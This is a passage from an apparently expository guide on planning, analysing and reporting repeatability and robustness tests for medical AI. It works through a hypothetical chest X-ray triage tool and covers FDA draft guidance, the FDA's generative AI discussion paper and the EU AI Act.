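The objection does matter when testers decide what to fix. A combined score can show that something went wrong without showing where, so testers should report results for the model alone, the person alone and the two together. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, the model alone did best, so a more accurate model might have helped the physicians little. In the heart scans that Gallant and colleagues studied, the AI missed many low ejection fractions even when an expert held the probe, so more training for the novices would probably not have helped much.

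## Planning a test: which variations, how severe, how many cases

A hospital cannot test a model under every condition that might change its results. Three scanners, five exposure levels, four patient positions and ten radiographers already make 600 combinations, before anyone repeats an image. A plan settles which of them to test and what result would be bad enough to act on:

1. State the intended use, including the patients, the user and the decision that depends on the output.
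2. List the variations that could foreseeably occur in that use.
3. Rank them by likelihood and harm.
4. Choose how severe to make each change, and which changes to combine.
5. Fix the acceptance criteria.
6. Choose the cases, and how many.
7. Run the test.
8. Analyse the results as planned.

Testers must set the pass criteria before running the test, because someone who has seen the results can nearly always choose a limit that the model meets.

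A hypothetical tool scores adult chest X-rays in an emergency department from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of a collapsed lung. A score of 50 or more moves the image to the front of the radiologists' queue. The hospital has three X-ray machines and takes 20,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 200 show a collapsed lung.

### Ranking the variations

Developers often skip this planning. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined just over 50 large general-purpose models trained on biomedical data and found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of them. The most common evidence of robustness was similar performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models. Only 9.8% were tested on data from external sites, 5.9% on deliberately shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data.

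Xian and colleagues argue that similar scores across datasets do not prove robustness, because we generally don't know how the datasets are related. Two chest X-ray collections might come from the same make of machine, in which case equal scores would not show how the model performs on images from another make. Or one collection might have worse images but easier cases, so the two differences cancel out.

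One proposal is to write a *robustness specification* for each task, listing the situations that matter most in real use. An example for a chatbot that sells over-the-counter medicines includes typing errors, missing patient details, drug interactions, non-existent drugs and requests for prescription medicines, which the chatbot must refuse. Another, for a tool that drafts MRI reports, includes scanners from the four largest manufacturers, common image artefacts and conversations of up to 15 turns. This tool may refuse when image quality is too low.

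The main alternative is to set a mathematical limit on how far an input may change, then search for any change within that limit that makes the model fail. This can uncover weaknesses that nobody thought to list, but many of the altered inputs would never occur in a clinic. The choice of approach can lead to completely different tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) compares two studies of medical image classifiers. One attacked a model for kidney cancer slides with deliberately manipulated images, and the other moved a tuberculosis model from Chinese X-rays to American ones.

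The two example specifications list situations without weighing them against one another. For the invented tool, a ranking might look like this:

| Variation | Images affected | What could go wrong | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | all those from the replaced machine | collapsed lungs wait in the ordinary queue every day until somebody notices | test first |
| Patient lying down | 30% | the air collects at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see, in some of the sickest patients | test first |
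| Different radiographer | all | the patient is slightly rotated or has not breathed in fully | test |
| Low exposure | 2–3% | noise hides the thin edge of the lung | test, combined with scanner |
| Left and right swapped | under 0.1% | very little, because the tool only sorts the queue | leave out |

If the tool also told doctors which lung had collapsed, an image with left and right swapped could lead them to put a drain in the wrong side, and the last row would move up the list. The intended use comes first because it affects this ranking.

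Rough arithmetic helps with the ranking. A variation that affects 30% of images and changes 1% of their decisions alters three decisions per 1,000 images, while one that affects 0.1% of images and changes every decision alters only one. But the tester has to guess how often decisions will change, which is what the test is meant to measure. A ranking also covers only the problems people have thought of, so it makes sense to keep part of the budget for cheap software changes that ranked low.

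### How severe a change should be

The severity of each change should be based on measurements of what happens in practice, because almost any model will pass if the change is too mild, and a change that is too strong makes the model fail on images that no clinic would produce. For example, *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tests a radiotherapy model by shifting scans by 3–5 mm and rotating them by 2–5°, to approximate the errors that remain after staff position a patient.

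For X-ray exposure, hospitals already have the records. Digital machines store a *deviation index*, which compares the exposure that reached the detector with the target:

deviation index = 10 × log₁₀(actual exposure / target exposure)

A value of −3 means about half the target exposure, and +3 about double. In *Bridging TG‐116 and TG‐232*, AbuAzzah, Alrehily and colleagues (2026) analysed 38,916 examinations on three makes of machine at one hospital. The average was −3.1, but they think many targets were badly set, so the spread around each group's own average is a better guide than the distance from the target. For examinations at the highest X-ray energies, mostly of the chest, their figures give a standard deviation of about 1.9 for that spread. If the spread is roughly normal, 95% of images have between 42% and 236% of the usual exposure.

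The hospital using the invented tool could set the mild level at 65% of the usual exposure (one standard deviation down) and the severe level at 42%. It should calculate these levels from its own records. *Evaluation of digital radiography practice using exposure index tracking* describes dividing such records by technologist, X-ray unit and protocol. This would also show how much exposure varies between operators.

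Published tests often go much further. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (Jiu, Nijjer and colleagues, 2025) simulated low exposure in steps, with 1,000/*s*² photons per pixel at severity *s*. Level 1 is a realistic low dose. Level 2 has a quarter as many photons as level 1, which lowers the deviation index by 6, or more than three of the standard deviations above. Level 10 has a hundredth as many as level 1, which lowers the index by 20, or nearly 11 standard deviations.

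Jiu and colleagues say that the top levels are stress tests rather than models of routine exposure, and that they chose their constants by rule of thumb instead of physical measurement. When they simulated severe electronic noise from the detector, one model's overlap with the correct lung outline fell by 0.843 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the highest level, the noise has a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white. They argue that this resembles the faintest parts of a real X-ray, such as the area behind the spine, but they added it to the whole image. The result shows that the model fails when the noise is severe enough, but a hospital would still need to know whether its own images come close to that level.

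A change can also be a realistic size but fail to simulate the intended difference. *Cracks in Embeddings* makes whole X-rays brighter or darker to simulate differences in exposure between scanners. More radiation made a darker image on film, but digital detectors can receive far more radiation and still produce an image of normal darkness (*Exposure index in digital radiography and its dependence on acquisition parameters*). Low exposure mainly shows up as noise, so a brightness test is better evidence about differences in image processing than in exposure.

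Some benchmarks define severity by how much the image changes. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) uses a similarity score on which 1 means identical, with level 1 at 0.90–0.98 and level 5 at 0.50–0.59. This makes blur and noise comparable, but it doesn't show how often either occurs in a clinic. A bigger visible change also doesn't always lower accuracy more. In *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested models on general questions about images, a mild blur resembling frosted glass lowered accuracy by 8.1 points on one benchmark, more than most of the severe changes did. Sometimes it lowered accuracy more than a stronger version of the same blur. A model that passes at the strongest level may therefore fail at a milder one, so testing only the strongest level isn't enough.

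### Testing changes together

The simplest design changes one factor at a time and returns everything else to normal. It is cheap, and it shows what caused any difference, but it misses *interactions*, where the effect of one change depends on another. Suppose the invented tool gives one patient these scores:

| | Usual exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 62 | 58 |
| Scanner B | 59 | 47 |

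A one-factor test starting from scanner A would measure every cell except the last. It would show a loss of 3 points from the scanner and 4 from low exposure, which add up to a predicted score of 55 with both. The actual score is 47, 8 points lower, because the two factors interact. That is below the threshold of 50, so this patient with a collapsed lung would wait in the ordinary queue.

On real X-ray machines, the difference between automatic and manual exposure control can vary by manufacturer. AbuAzzah and colleagues compared manual settings with automatic control, in which the machine ends the exposure itself. The deviation index was 2.4 higher with automatic control on Samsung machines but 1.2 lower on GE machines. Staff may have used automatic control for different kinds of examination, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a tester who had studied only the Samsung machines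 would have expected the wrong direction on the GE ones.

In the most dramatic example, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), models that control robots succeeded in 69.6–99.2% of attempts under single changes but only 9.2–12.9% under certain combinations. The paper notes that a fall below the worst single result does not prove that the changes interact, because separate failures can add up. But separate failures cannot explain the whole drop here, because two of the combinations contained only two changes. Even if each change had spoiled a different 30.4% of attempts (the highest failure rate under any single change), about 39% would still have succeeded.

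*TESTNAV* (2026) points out that a standard image benchmark applies its 19 kinds of corruption separately and so can't detect interactions between them. Testing every combination is unrealistic, because ten factors with two levels each make 1,024 combinations, and *TestifAI* (2026) notes that nobody can anticipate every combination. But ten factors make only 45 pairs, and a hospital can test only those near the top of its ranking.

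In a *crossed* design, every level of one factor occurs with every level of another. For the invented tool, two radiographers would each X-ray every subject on all three scanners, and take each image twice:

3 scanners × 2 radiographers × 2 repeats = 12 images per subject

Measuring every subject under every condition separates the effects of the scanner, the radiographer, their interaction and the repeat error. It also shows whether a scanner affects some subjects more than others, which Ye and colleagues note is impossible if each subject is measured under only one condition.

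In a *nested* design, each level of one factor occurs within only one level of another. If each scanner were in a different building with its own staff, radiographers would be nested within scanners, and any difference between two scanners would include the difference between their staff. Repeated questions to a language model are nested within sessions. The model that estimated fluid around the lungs was much more consistent within a session than between sessions, so 20 runs in one session would have given a falsely reassuring result. Two runs in each of ten sessions, also 20 runs in total, would have been far more informative.

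The plan has twelve images per subject but only two radiographers. Ye and colleagues explain that two conditions are enough to estimate the difference between them, but not how much such conditions vary in general. The plan can therefore compare these two radiographers, but it provides almost no information about the hospital's others. The scanners are less of a problem because the hospital owns only three.

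### Why no patient gets 12 X-rays

With 35 patients, the crossed design would need 420 X-rays. The dose from each is small, but the principles of radiation protection require every exposure to be justified and the dose to be as low as reasonably achievable. At least ten of each patient's 12 images would do nothing for that patient. Somebody with a collapsed lung also shouldn't be moving between three X-ray rooms. The hospital has to split the plan into parts that use different material:

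| Question | Material | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the scanners and radiographers produce different images? | a chest phantom, with all 12 images | the tool may behave differently on a phantom |
| How much do scores vary between images of one patient? | archived pairs taken close together | staff had a reason for taking the second image |
| Does low exposure change decisions, and does this depend on the scanner? | archived images from each scanner, with simulated noise | the simulation may leave out other effects of low exposure |

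Images of the phantom show how noise and sharpness differ between machines, which helps make the simulation realistic. The simulation can only add noise, so the starting images should be well exposed. The tester can add noise to each original image to simulate 65% and 42% exposure, then compare the scores for all three versions. This tests every patient at every exposure level without extra radiation.

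Archived pairs are the best evidence about real patients, if the tester checks why each image was repeated. A second X-ray may have been taken because the first was badly positioned, which would exaggerate the repeat error in ordinary images. It may also have been taken after a chest drain was inserted, in which case the lung really has changed. The archive needs to preserve this information. AbuAzzah and colleagues could not reliably identify repeat images because anonymisation had removed the labels. Screening trials are another source. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* tested software on archived scans from one such trial, which were taken on older CT machines with varied settings.

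### Acceptance criteria

An acceptance criterion should be based on what happens to patients. Suppose the hospital plans to replace all three machines with a new model, and the doctors who use the tool decide they can tolerate at most six extra patients a year with a collapsed lung waiting in the ordinary queue because of the change. If the tool now flags nearly all of the 200 patients a year who have a collapsed lung, no more than 3% of them may lose their flag on the new machines.

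Low exposure affects only about 2.5% of images, or about five patients with a collapsed lung each year. Even if it caused the model to miss one in five of these patients, only one patient a year would be delayed, so the same reasoning permits a looser limit. The hospital may still want a stricter limit, particularly if low exposure is most common in large patients, who would then bear nearly all of the risk.

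A tool that flagged every image would pass a test that only counted lost flags, so the plan also needs accuracy limits, such as a minimum share of collapsed lungs flagged under each test condition and a maximum share of healthy patients flagged by mistake.

The criterion must also say how to treat uncertainty. Ye and colleagues describe a test that assumes the within-subject standard deviation does not exceed a fixed limit unless the data show otherwise. With 35 pairs of images, a model would still pass if its estimated standard deviation was 19% above the limit, and with ten pairs the estimate could be 35% above. This gives developers a reason to run small tests. A safer rule requires the top of the 95% confidence interval to be below the limit. With 35 pairs, the estimate could then be no more than 77% of the limit.

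### How many patients

For the within-subject standard deviation, the interval depends on *n*(*m* − 1), where *n* is the number of patients and *m* is the number of images of each. It runs from

estimate × √(*n*(*m* − 1) / upper χ² value) to estimate × √(*n*(*m* − 1) / lower χ² value)

The χ² (chi-squared) values come from a standard table. For 35 patients imaged twice, they are 53.2 and 20.6, so the interval runs from 0.81 to 1.30 times the estimate. If the invented tool's estimated standard deviation is 3 points, the true value could plausibly be between 2.4 and 3.9 points, and the repeatability coefficient between 6.7 and 10.8.

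Statisticians have recommended 35 patients as a general rule for a test-retest study. A doctor who later uses the study's repeatability coefficient as a threshold for real change expects it to classify 95% of unchanged patients correctly. Because the coefficient is an estimate, the true percentage may be lower. The last column gives a lower limit for that percentage, with 95% confidence, using the formula in *A statistical framework for planning and analysing test-retest studies* (Danzer, Eveslage and colleagues, 2023).

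| Patients imaged twice | 95% interval, as a multiple of the estimate | Unchanged patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 to 1.75 | at least 78% |
| 20 | 0.77 to 1.44 | at least 85% |
| 35 | 0.81 to 1.30 | at least 88% |
| 54 | 0.84 to 1.23 | at least 90% |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | at least 92% |

The rule of 35 keeps the average close to 95%, but Danzer and colleagues calculate a 40% chance that any one study will fall below 94%. A result of 93% would hardly matter to most patients. The 78% for ten patients is much more worrying, because the researchers report that test-retest studies commonly have only 10 to 20 patients.

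Extra images per patient can partly replace extra patients. Eighteen patients with three images each give about as precise an estimate of repeat error as 35 patients with two, and need 54 images instead of 70. This assumes that the repeat error is equally large in every patient, which is harder to check with only 18.

Estimating a flip rate takes more patients. If the true rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no flips in 100 independent pairs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher with the same confidence would take 299 pairs without a flip.

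For the new machines, the 3% limit applies to patients whose collapsed lung the tool flagged on the old machines, so all 100 pairs must come from such patients. Among 100 ordinary emergency patients, only one would have a collapsed lung. The pairs must also be independent. Four pairs from each of 25 patients make 100 pairs, but if a patient's other pairs are likely to flip when the first one does, the 100 may give only as much information as about 40 independent pairs. Seeing no flips would then rule out only flip rates above about 7%.

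A good model can also easily fail a small test. If the new machines really caused only 1% of patients to lose their flag, the tool would have a 63% chance of at least one flip in 100 pairs, which would fail it. With 300 pairs, the hospital could allow up to three flips with the same protection against a bad model, and the good model would pass 65% of the time. One hospital would take years to collect that many pairs, so several hospitals buying the same machine would do better to pool theirs.

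### Running and analysing the test

Before the run, the tester should fix the model version, threshold and main comparison. Shuffling the order of the conditions prevents a fault on one day from looking like an effect of one scanner. The results should include images that the tool rejects or fails to process, because in practice each would come from a real patient. Ye and colleagues also suggest checking repeatability in a first group of subjects before continuing, which can avoid a full study of an obviously unsteady model.

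The analysis has to match the criterion. *Comparing the Output of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in Detecting Radiological Signs* compared a tuberculosis model's results on digital chest X-rays and on phone photographs of the same X-rays on film. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, found no significant difference (p = 0.58), yet the result changed in 9.5% of pairs. McNemar's test only checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. For the invented tool, a new flag on one patient does not make up for a lost flag on another patient's collapsed lung.

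### Tuning a model to the test

A developer who knows the test can train for it. *MedMNIST-C* (2024) is a public set of simulated faults in medical images, such as noise, blur and changes of contrast, each at five levels of severity. It is meant both for testing classifiers and for making them more robust. Training on realistic variations is good practice, and *FUTURE-AI* recommends it. But if a developer trains on the same simulated blur that the test uses, a good score mostly shows that the model has learned to handle that blur. The test should include some kinds of change absent from training, as well as new images.

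Repeated testing causes a similar problem even when nobody trains on the test images. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a model on the same 100 pairs, and every version has a true flip rate of 4%, above the limit of 3%. Each version has a 1.7% chance of passing by showing no flips. If the versions flip on unrelated cases, there is a 29% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will submit that version.

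Somebody other than the developer should hold the final test data. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray models, the organisers altered the test images. The best model's average precision on one task fell from 0.585 to 0.529, and most other teams' scores also fell.

A hospital is a natural holder of the test images, because it already has them and knows its own equipment. But many hospitals lack the staff to run such a test, and few have 100 suitable pairs. An independent laboratory could hold pooled data from several hospitals, as long as the developer does not choose the cases. Xian and colleagues want researchers to agree widely on the specification, which requires publishing it. The list of variations and the pass marks can be public while the images stay secret.

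Keeping the test cases secret makes faults harder to fix, because a developer who learns only that the tool failed on one scanner has little information about why. The test's holder could release a separate set of practice cases, report the locked test's results by condition instead of by patient, and limit how many versions each developer may submit. Some of the locked cases will still need replacing every year or so, because developers learn a little about them from each reported result.

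## Reporting the results, and what regulators ask for

A hospital that reads a test report usually cannot rerun the test, so it has to judge the result from what the testers wrote down. It needs to know:

- The exact version of the model, its threshold and its settings. For a language model, these include the prompt, the temperature, the dates and the service that ran it, since Suzuki got different results from the same model through two services.
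- What the testers changed and what they held fixed.
- How severe each change was, and which records or measurements the levels came from.
- How many patients the test covered, and how many images or runs there were for each.
- Which cases the testers left out, and how they counted runs that failed.
- The repeat error in the units doctors use, with a confidence interval.
- The flip rate at the threshold in use, in each direction.
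- Accuracy under each condition, since a model that gives everybody the same answer never flips.
- Results for each group of patients, and for the worst condition as well as the average.
- The acceptance criteria, and the date on which the testers fixed them.

### A one-page example

The table below shows invented results for the tool from the previous section, which scores chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

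| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Tool | Version 2.3. Scores of 50 or more move an X-ray to the front of the queue. Users cannot change any settings. |
| Criteria, fixed on 4 May, before the run on 1 June | 1. The interval for the within-subject SD ends below 4 points. 2. On every scanner, the interval for flags lost at 42% exposure ends below 10%. 3. At every exposure, the interval for false alarms ends below 15%. |
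| Repeat test | 60 archived pairs of X-rays, each pair from one patient on one scanner within an hour. Testers excluded 6 pairs because staff had inserted a chest drain in between, leaving 54. |
| Stress test | Simulated noise equivalent to 65% and 42% of the usual exposure, one and two standard deviations below average in the hospital's records. Nothing else changed. One simulated image per patient at each level. |
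| Patients in the stress test | 309 with a collapsed lung, confirmed by two radiologists. The tool flagged 300 (97%) at the usual exposure, 100 on each of three scanners. Another 300 patients had no collapsed lung. |
| Failed runs | The tool rejected three images, all from scanner C at 42% exposure. Testers counted them as lost flags. |
| Repeat error | Within-subject SD 3.0 points (2.5 to 3.7). Repeatability coefficient 8.3 points (7.0 to 10.2). |
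| Flips between ordinary repeats | 2 of 54 pairs, or 3.7% (0.5% to 13%), one in each direction. |
| Flags lost at 65% exposure | 2 of 300, or 0.7% (0.1% to 2.4%). |
| Flags lost at 42% exposure | 16 of 300, or 5.3% (3.1% to 8.5%). |
| Worst condition | Scanner C at 42% exposure: 11 of 100 flags lost (5.6% to 19%). Scanner A lost 2 and scanner B lost 3. |
| Patient groups at 42% exposure | Body mass index of 30 or more: 9 of 80 flags lost, or 11% (5.3% to 20%). Others: 7 of 220, or 3.2% (1.3% to 6.4%). |
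| False alarms | 24, 25 and 27 of 300 at the usual, 65% and 42% exposures. The highest rate is 9.0% (6.0% to 12.8%). |
| Result | Passed criteria 1 and 3. Failed criterion 2 on scanner C. |

The average over the three scanners would have passed the second criterion, because its interval ends at 8.5%. Only the separate result for scanner C shows the problem. The cause is uncertain because each scanner had different patients. If staff send larger patients to scanner C, body size could explain some of the lost flags. The testers should check this by comparing patients of similar size.

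Readers can also use the table to challenge the verdict. About five patients a year have both a collapsed lung and an exposure this low, so losing 5.3% of their flags would delay roughly one patient every four years. Some doctors would accept that and call the second criterion too strict. They can argue for a looser limit in the next test, but changing it for this one would defeat the purpose of setting it beforehand.

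### "ICC 0.95, robust"

A brochure could report the same repeat test as "ICC 0.95, robust". If the patients' true scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, the ICC would be 169 / (169 + 9) = 0.95. That figure would be accurate, but readers would not learn about scanner C from it.

A reader cannot calculate the size of the error from the ICC either, because the ICC also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. With an ICC of 0.95, the repeatability coefficient would be about 6 points if the true scores had a standard deviation of 10, and about 19 points if the standard deviation were 30.

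"Robust" is even less informative. The testers might have tried three scanners, or only made the images slightly brighter.

### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Five guidelines are relevant to these tests. GRRAS (Kottner and colleagues, 2011) covers studies of reliability and agreement. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and TRIPOD-LLM (2025) adapts it to language models. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and CLAIM, updated in 2024, is for AI in medical imaging.

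| Guideline | Repeatability | Robustness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRRAS | numbers of subjects, raters and repeats; time between repeats; independence and blinding; reliability and agreement with their uncertainty | no specific item | nothing on software settings or flips at a threshold |
| TRIPOD+AI | no specific item | performance in key subgroups; differences between hospitals, if examined; handling of poor-quality inputs | authors can comply after scoring each patient once |
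| TRIPOD-LLM | model version, seed, temperature and consistency of outputs | how researchers designed and chose their prompts | no minimum number of runs and no required test of rewording |
| STARD-AI | no specific item | any analyses of variability in accuracy | authors can comply without a repeat test |
| CLAIM | variability between and within the people who label the images | a robustness or sensitivity analysis | the repeatability item concerns the labellers, not the model |

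GRRAS is the most useful reporting guideline for a repeatability test, although it was written for human raters and measuring instruments. It calls for measures of both reliability (such as an ICC) and agreement (such as limits of agreement), so reporting only an ICC of 0.95 would not satisfy it.

Reporting guidance for diagnostic accuracy studies has become weaker on reproducibility. The 2003 STARD checklist had two items on test reproducibility, one for the methods and one for the results, for studies that had measured it. The 2015 revision dropped both. STARD-AI builds on the 2015 version, and its additions mainly concern datasets, the AI test and its evaluation, and bias and fairness.

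CLAIM includes robustness, but its original explanation describes an analysis of how the model responds to "various assumptions or initial conditions". Retraining a model with five random seeds would fit that description, and testing it on images from a different scanner might too, so an author can tick the item after doing either.

None of the five guidelines has an item for the share of patients whose decision flips, or for the worst condition tested. They cover how to write up a study, so they do little to make researchers run a repeat test in the first place. Researchers reporting a repeat test could use GRRAS alongside whichever of the other four fits the model, and add any items from the list above that those two leave out.

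### The FDA's draft guidance

Regulators can ask for a test that the developer has not done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what companies should submit for devices that use AI. The draft isn't binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation.

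The draft's list of study results includes an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible, and appropriate". The data may come from phantoms, simulations, contrived samples (made to imitate a patient's) or real patients. FDA says a device might not need such a study because repeating the test could be harmful, as with radiation or an invasive procedure, or because the patient's condition may change from moment to moment, so that no two measurements have the same true value.

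Companies should likewise assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use", as appropriate to the risk. An appendix mentions rotated images, changes in lighting and random noise, and specifically refers to apps that examine skin lesions with an ordinary phone camera. Young and colleagues tested melanoma models in 2021 and found that alterations of this kind changed some of the models' decisions.

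FDA suggests the within-subject standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, both calculated from a continuous output such as a probability. The coefficient of variation can be misleading for a risk score. If one patient's score goes from 1 to 3, the coefficient of variation is 71%. If another patient's goes from 45 to 55, it is only 14%, even though that patient has crossed a threshold of 50. FDA's draft does not list the flip rate among its key statistics for these studies.

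Other parts of the draft match the reporting list closely:

- Companies should fix their success criteria before the study and justify them clinically.
- They should analyse subgroups, including the make of equipment and, where relevant, the user's level of skill.
- They should report any differences between the version they tested and the version they release.
- They should allow for repeated measurements from the same patient when they calculate confidence intervals.
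- They should not generally base the main result on an estimate without its uncertainty.

The draft's advice on rejected images is particularly useful: run a worst-case analysis that counts every one as a failure. Many tools reject images that they classify as low quality, and FDA warns that some of these may be good images of difficult cases. Suppose tool A rejects 10 of 100 images and gets 86 of the remaining 90 right, while tool B processes all 100 and gets 90 right. Tool A's accuracy looks better, at 96% against 90%, but the worst-case analysis would lower it to 86%.

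Much like FUTURE-AI, the draft doesn't specify a number of repeats, the severity of a stress test or a limit on repeat error. A single set of numbers could hardly suit both a skin app and an MRI measurement, and companies can ask the agency for feedback on their plans before they submit. But "when feasible, and appropriate" gives companies a lot of discretion over whether to test repeatability. Radiation is a good reason not to X-ray a patient twelve times, but a company could still use archived pairs or a phantom. It would be better if a company that skipped the test had to explain why none of the permitted kinds of data would work.

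The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA listed it among its top priorities to finalise in fiscal year 2027, which began that month (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The agency stresses on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will have to submit.

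The paper proposes benchmarking these devices on up to ten elements, chosen according to each device's use and risk. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through the agency's reviews, lists all ten. One element combines robustness, reliability and reproducibility. Testers would examine it with repeated runs, paraphrases, reordered inputs and long conversations.

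An FDA advisory committee had already recommended that evaluation of generative AI devices before sale include their repeatability and reproducibility, their error and hallucination rates, and results from stress tests, according to a summary published by the FDA. The committee noted that companies may struggle to provide this evidence when their device relies on another company's model. That reliance makes it harder to explain why a device's answers vary, but the company can still measure the variation by running its device repeatedly.

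Reports should give separate results for each of the four kinds of test in the proposed element. If a device changes its advice in 6% of repeated runs and 8% of paraphrased ones, rewording may add only about 2 percentage points, which a combined score would hide. Tests of long conversations also differ from the other three because a patient may supply a fact that should change the answer.

A device that sent every patient to the emergency department would score perfectly on all four. Another of the ten elements guards against this by covering unnecessary referrals to urgent care as well as missed ones. According to Innolitics, the proposal also applies to the finished device that users would encounter, not just the underlying model. This matters because the prompt, the settings and the service can all affect repeatability.

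After benchmarking, companies would confirm the results in more realistic settings. The options range from running the device on past patients' data to conducting a prospective study. One option is "shadow" use, in which the device processes current cases but nobody acts on its outputs. If the company ran every case several times, shadow use could provide test-retest data with little extra work.

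### Comments on the paper

The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, responded in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It supports rigorous evaluation and judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. But it argues that the agency's criteria for placing a device on either scale are not clear enough, so two companies might describe similar devices differently.

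The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also objects to the paper's "competency-based" approach, modelled on how doctors are assessed. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when a patient needs urgent care, with a clear account of where the device is unreliable. This argument is strong for repeatability, because a language model could give the same triage advice every time and still vary in the doses it recommends. A hospital would then learn little about either task from a general consistency score. The two approaches are compatible if the agency reports each element by task.

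Innolitics, a consultancy, likes the idea of shared benchmarks because reviewers could compare scores across devices. But developers can train on a public test, and Innolitics reports that the agency's paper lists this kind of contamination among its concerns. The locked test sets described in the previous section would reduce the problem, but they would need funding.

Healthcare providers' main concern is who will be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Provider groups want technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The makers do know their models best, and they can run thousands of repeat tests at little cost. But a maker cannot test every hospital's scanners, record system and staff,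 so a hospital would still have reason to run a small test of its own even if the law put all the responsibility on the maker.

### Testing before or after sale

The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports the change, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a model at one moment and that monitoring can catch failures nobody predicted. The consultancy has a commercial interest, since its clients would save money on studies.

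The argument is fairly convincing for rare failures and for changes in the mix of patients. It is much weaker for repeatability, which can be measured before sale with little effort and no reference standard. Ordinary monitoring would probably miss poor repeatability, because the model runs only once for most patients and nobody sees whether a second run would give a different answer.

Monitoring also depends on an earlier repeatability test. Innolitics has proposed rerunning a fixed test every night to detect when a supplier changes its model without warning. Suppose the test has 500 questions, and an unchanged device gives a different answer to 5% of them from one night to the next. About 25 changed answers would be normal, with a standard deviation of at most about 5, so 40 changed answers would be a reasonable trigger for an investigation. Without the 5% rate from the earlier test, the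 device maker could not tell whether 25 changed answers were normal variation or the result of a new model.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people or other systems interact with them. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

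The article does not mention repeatability by name or set any limits. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that users can expect. But neither article specifies which robustness tests a company must run. A hospital could therefore receive a statement about robustness and still have to ask how much the output changes on a second scan of the same patient.

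The Act originally applied these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in negotiations in 2026 Parliament and the Council both backed 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to another part of the Act, where Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Companies should check the law in force before relying on either date. Regardless of these changes, EU medical device law already requires software to be designed for repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use.
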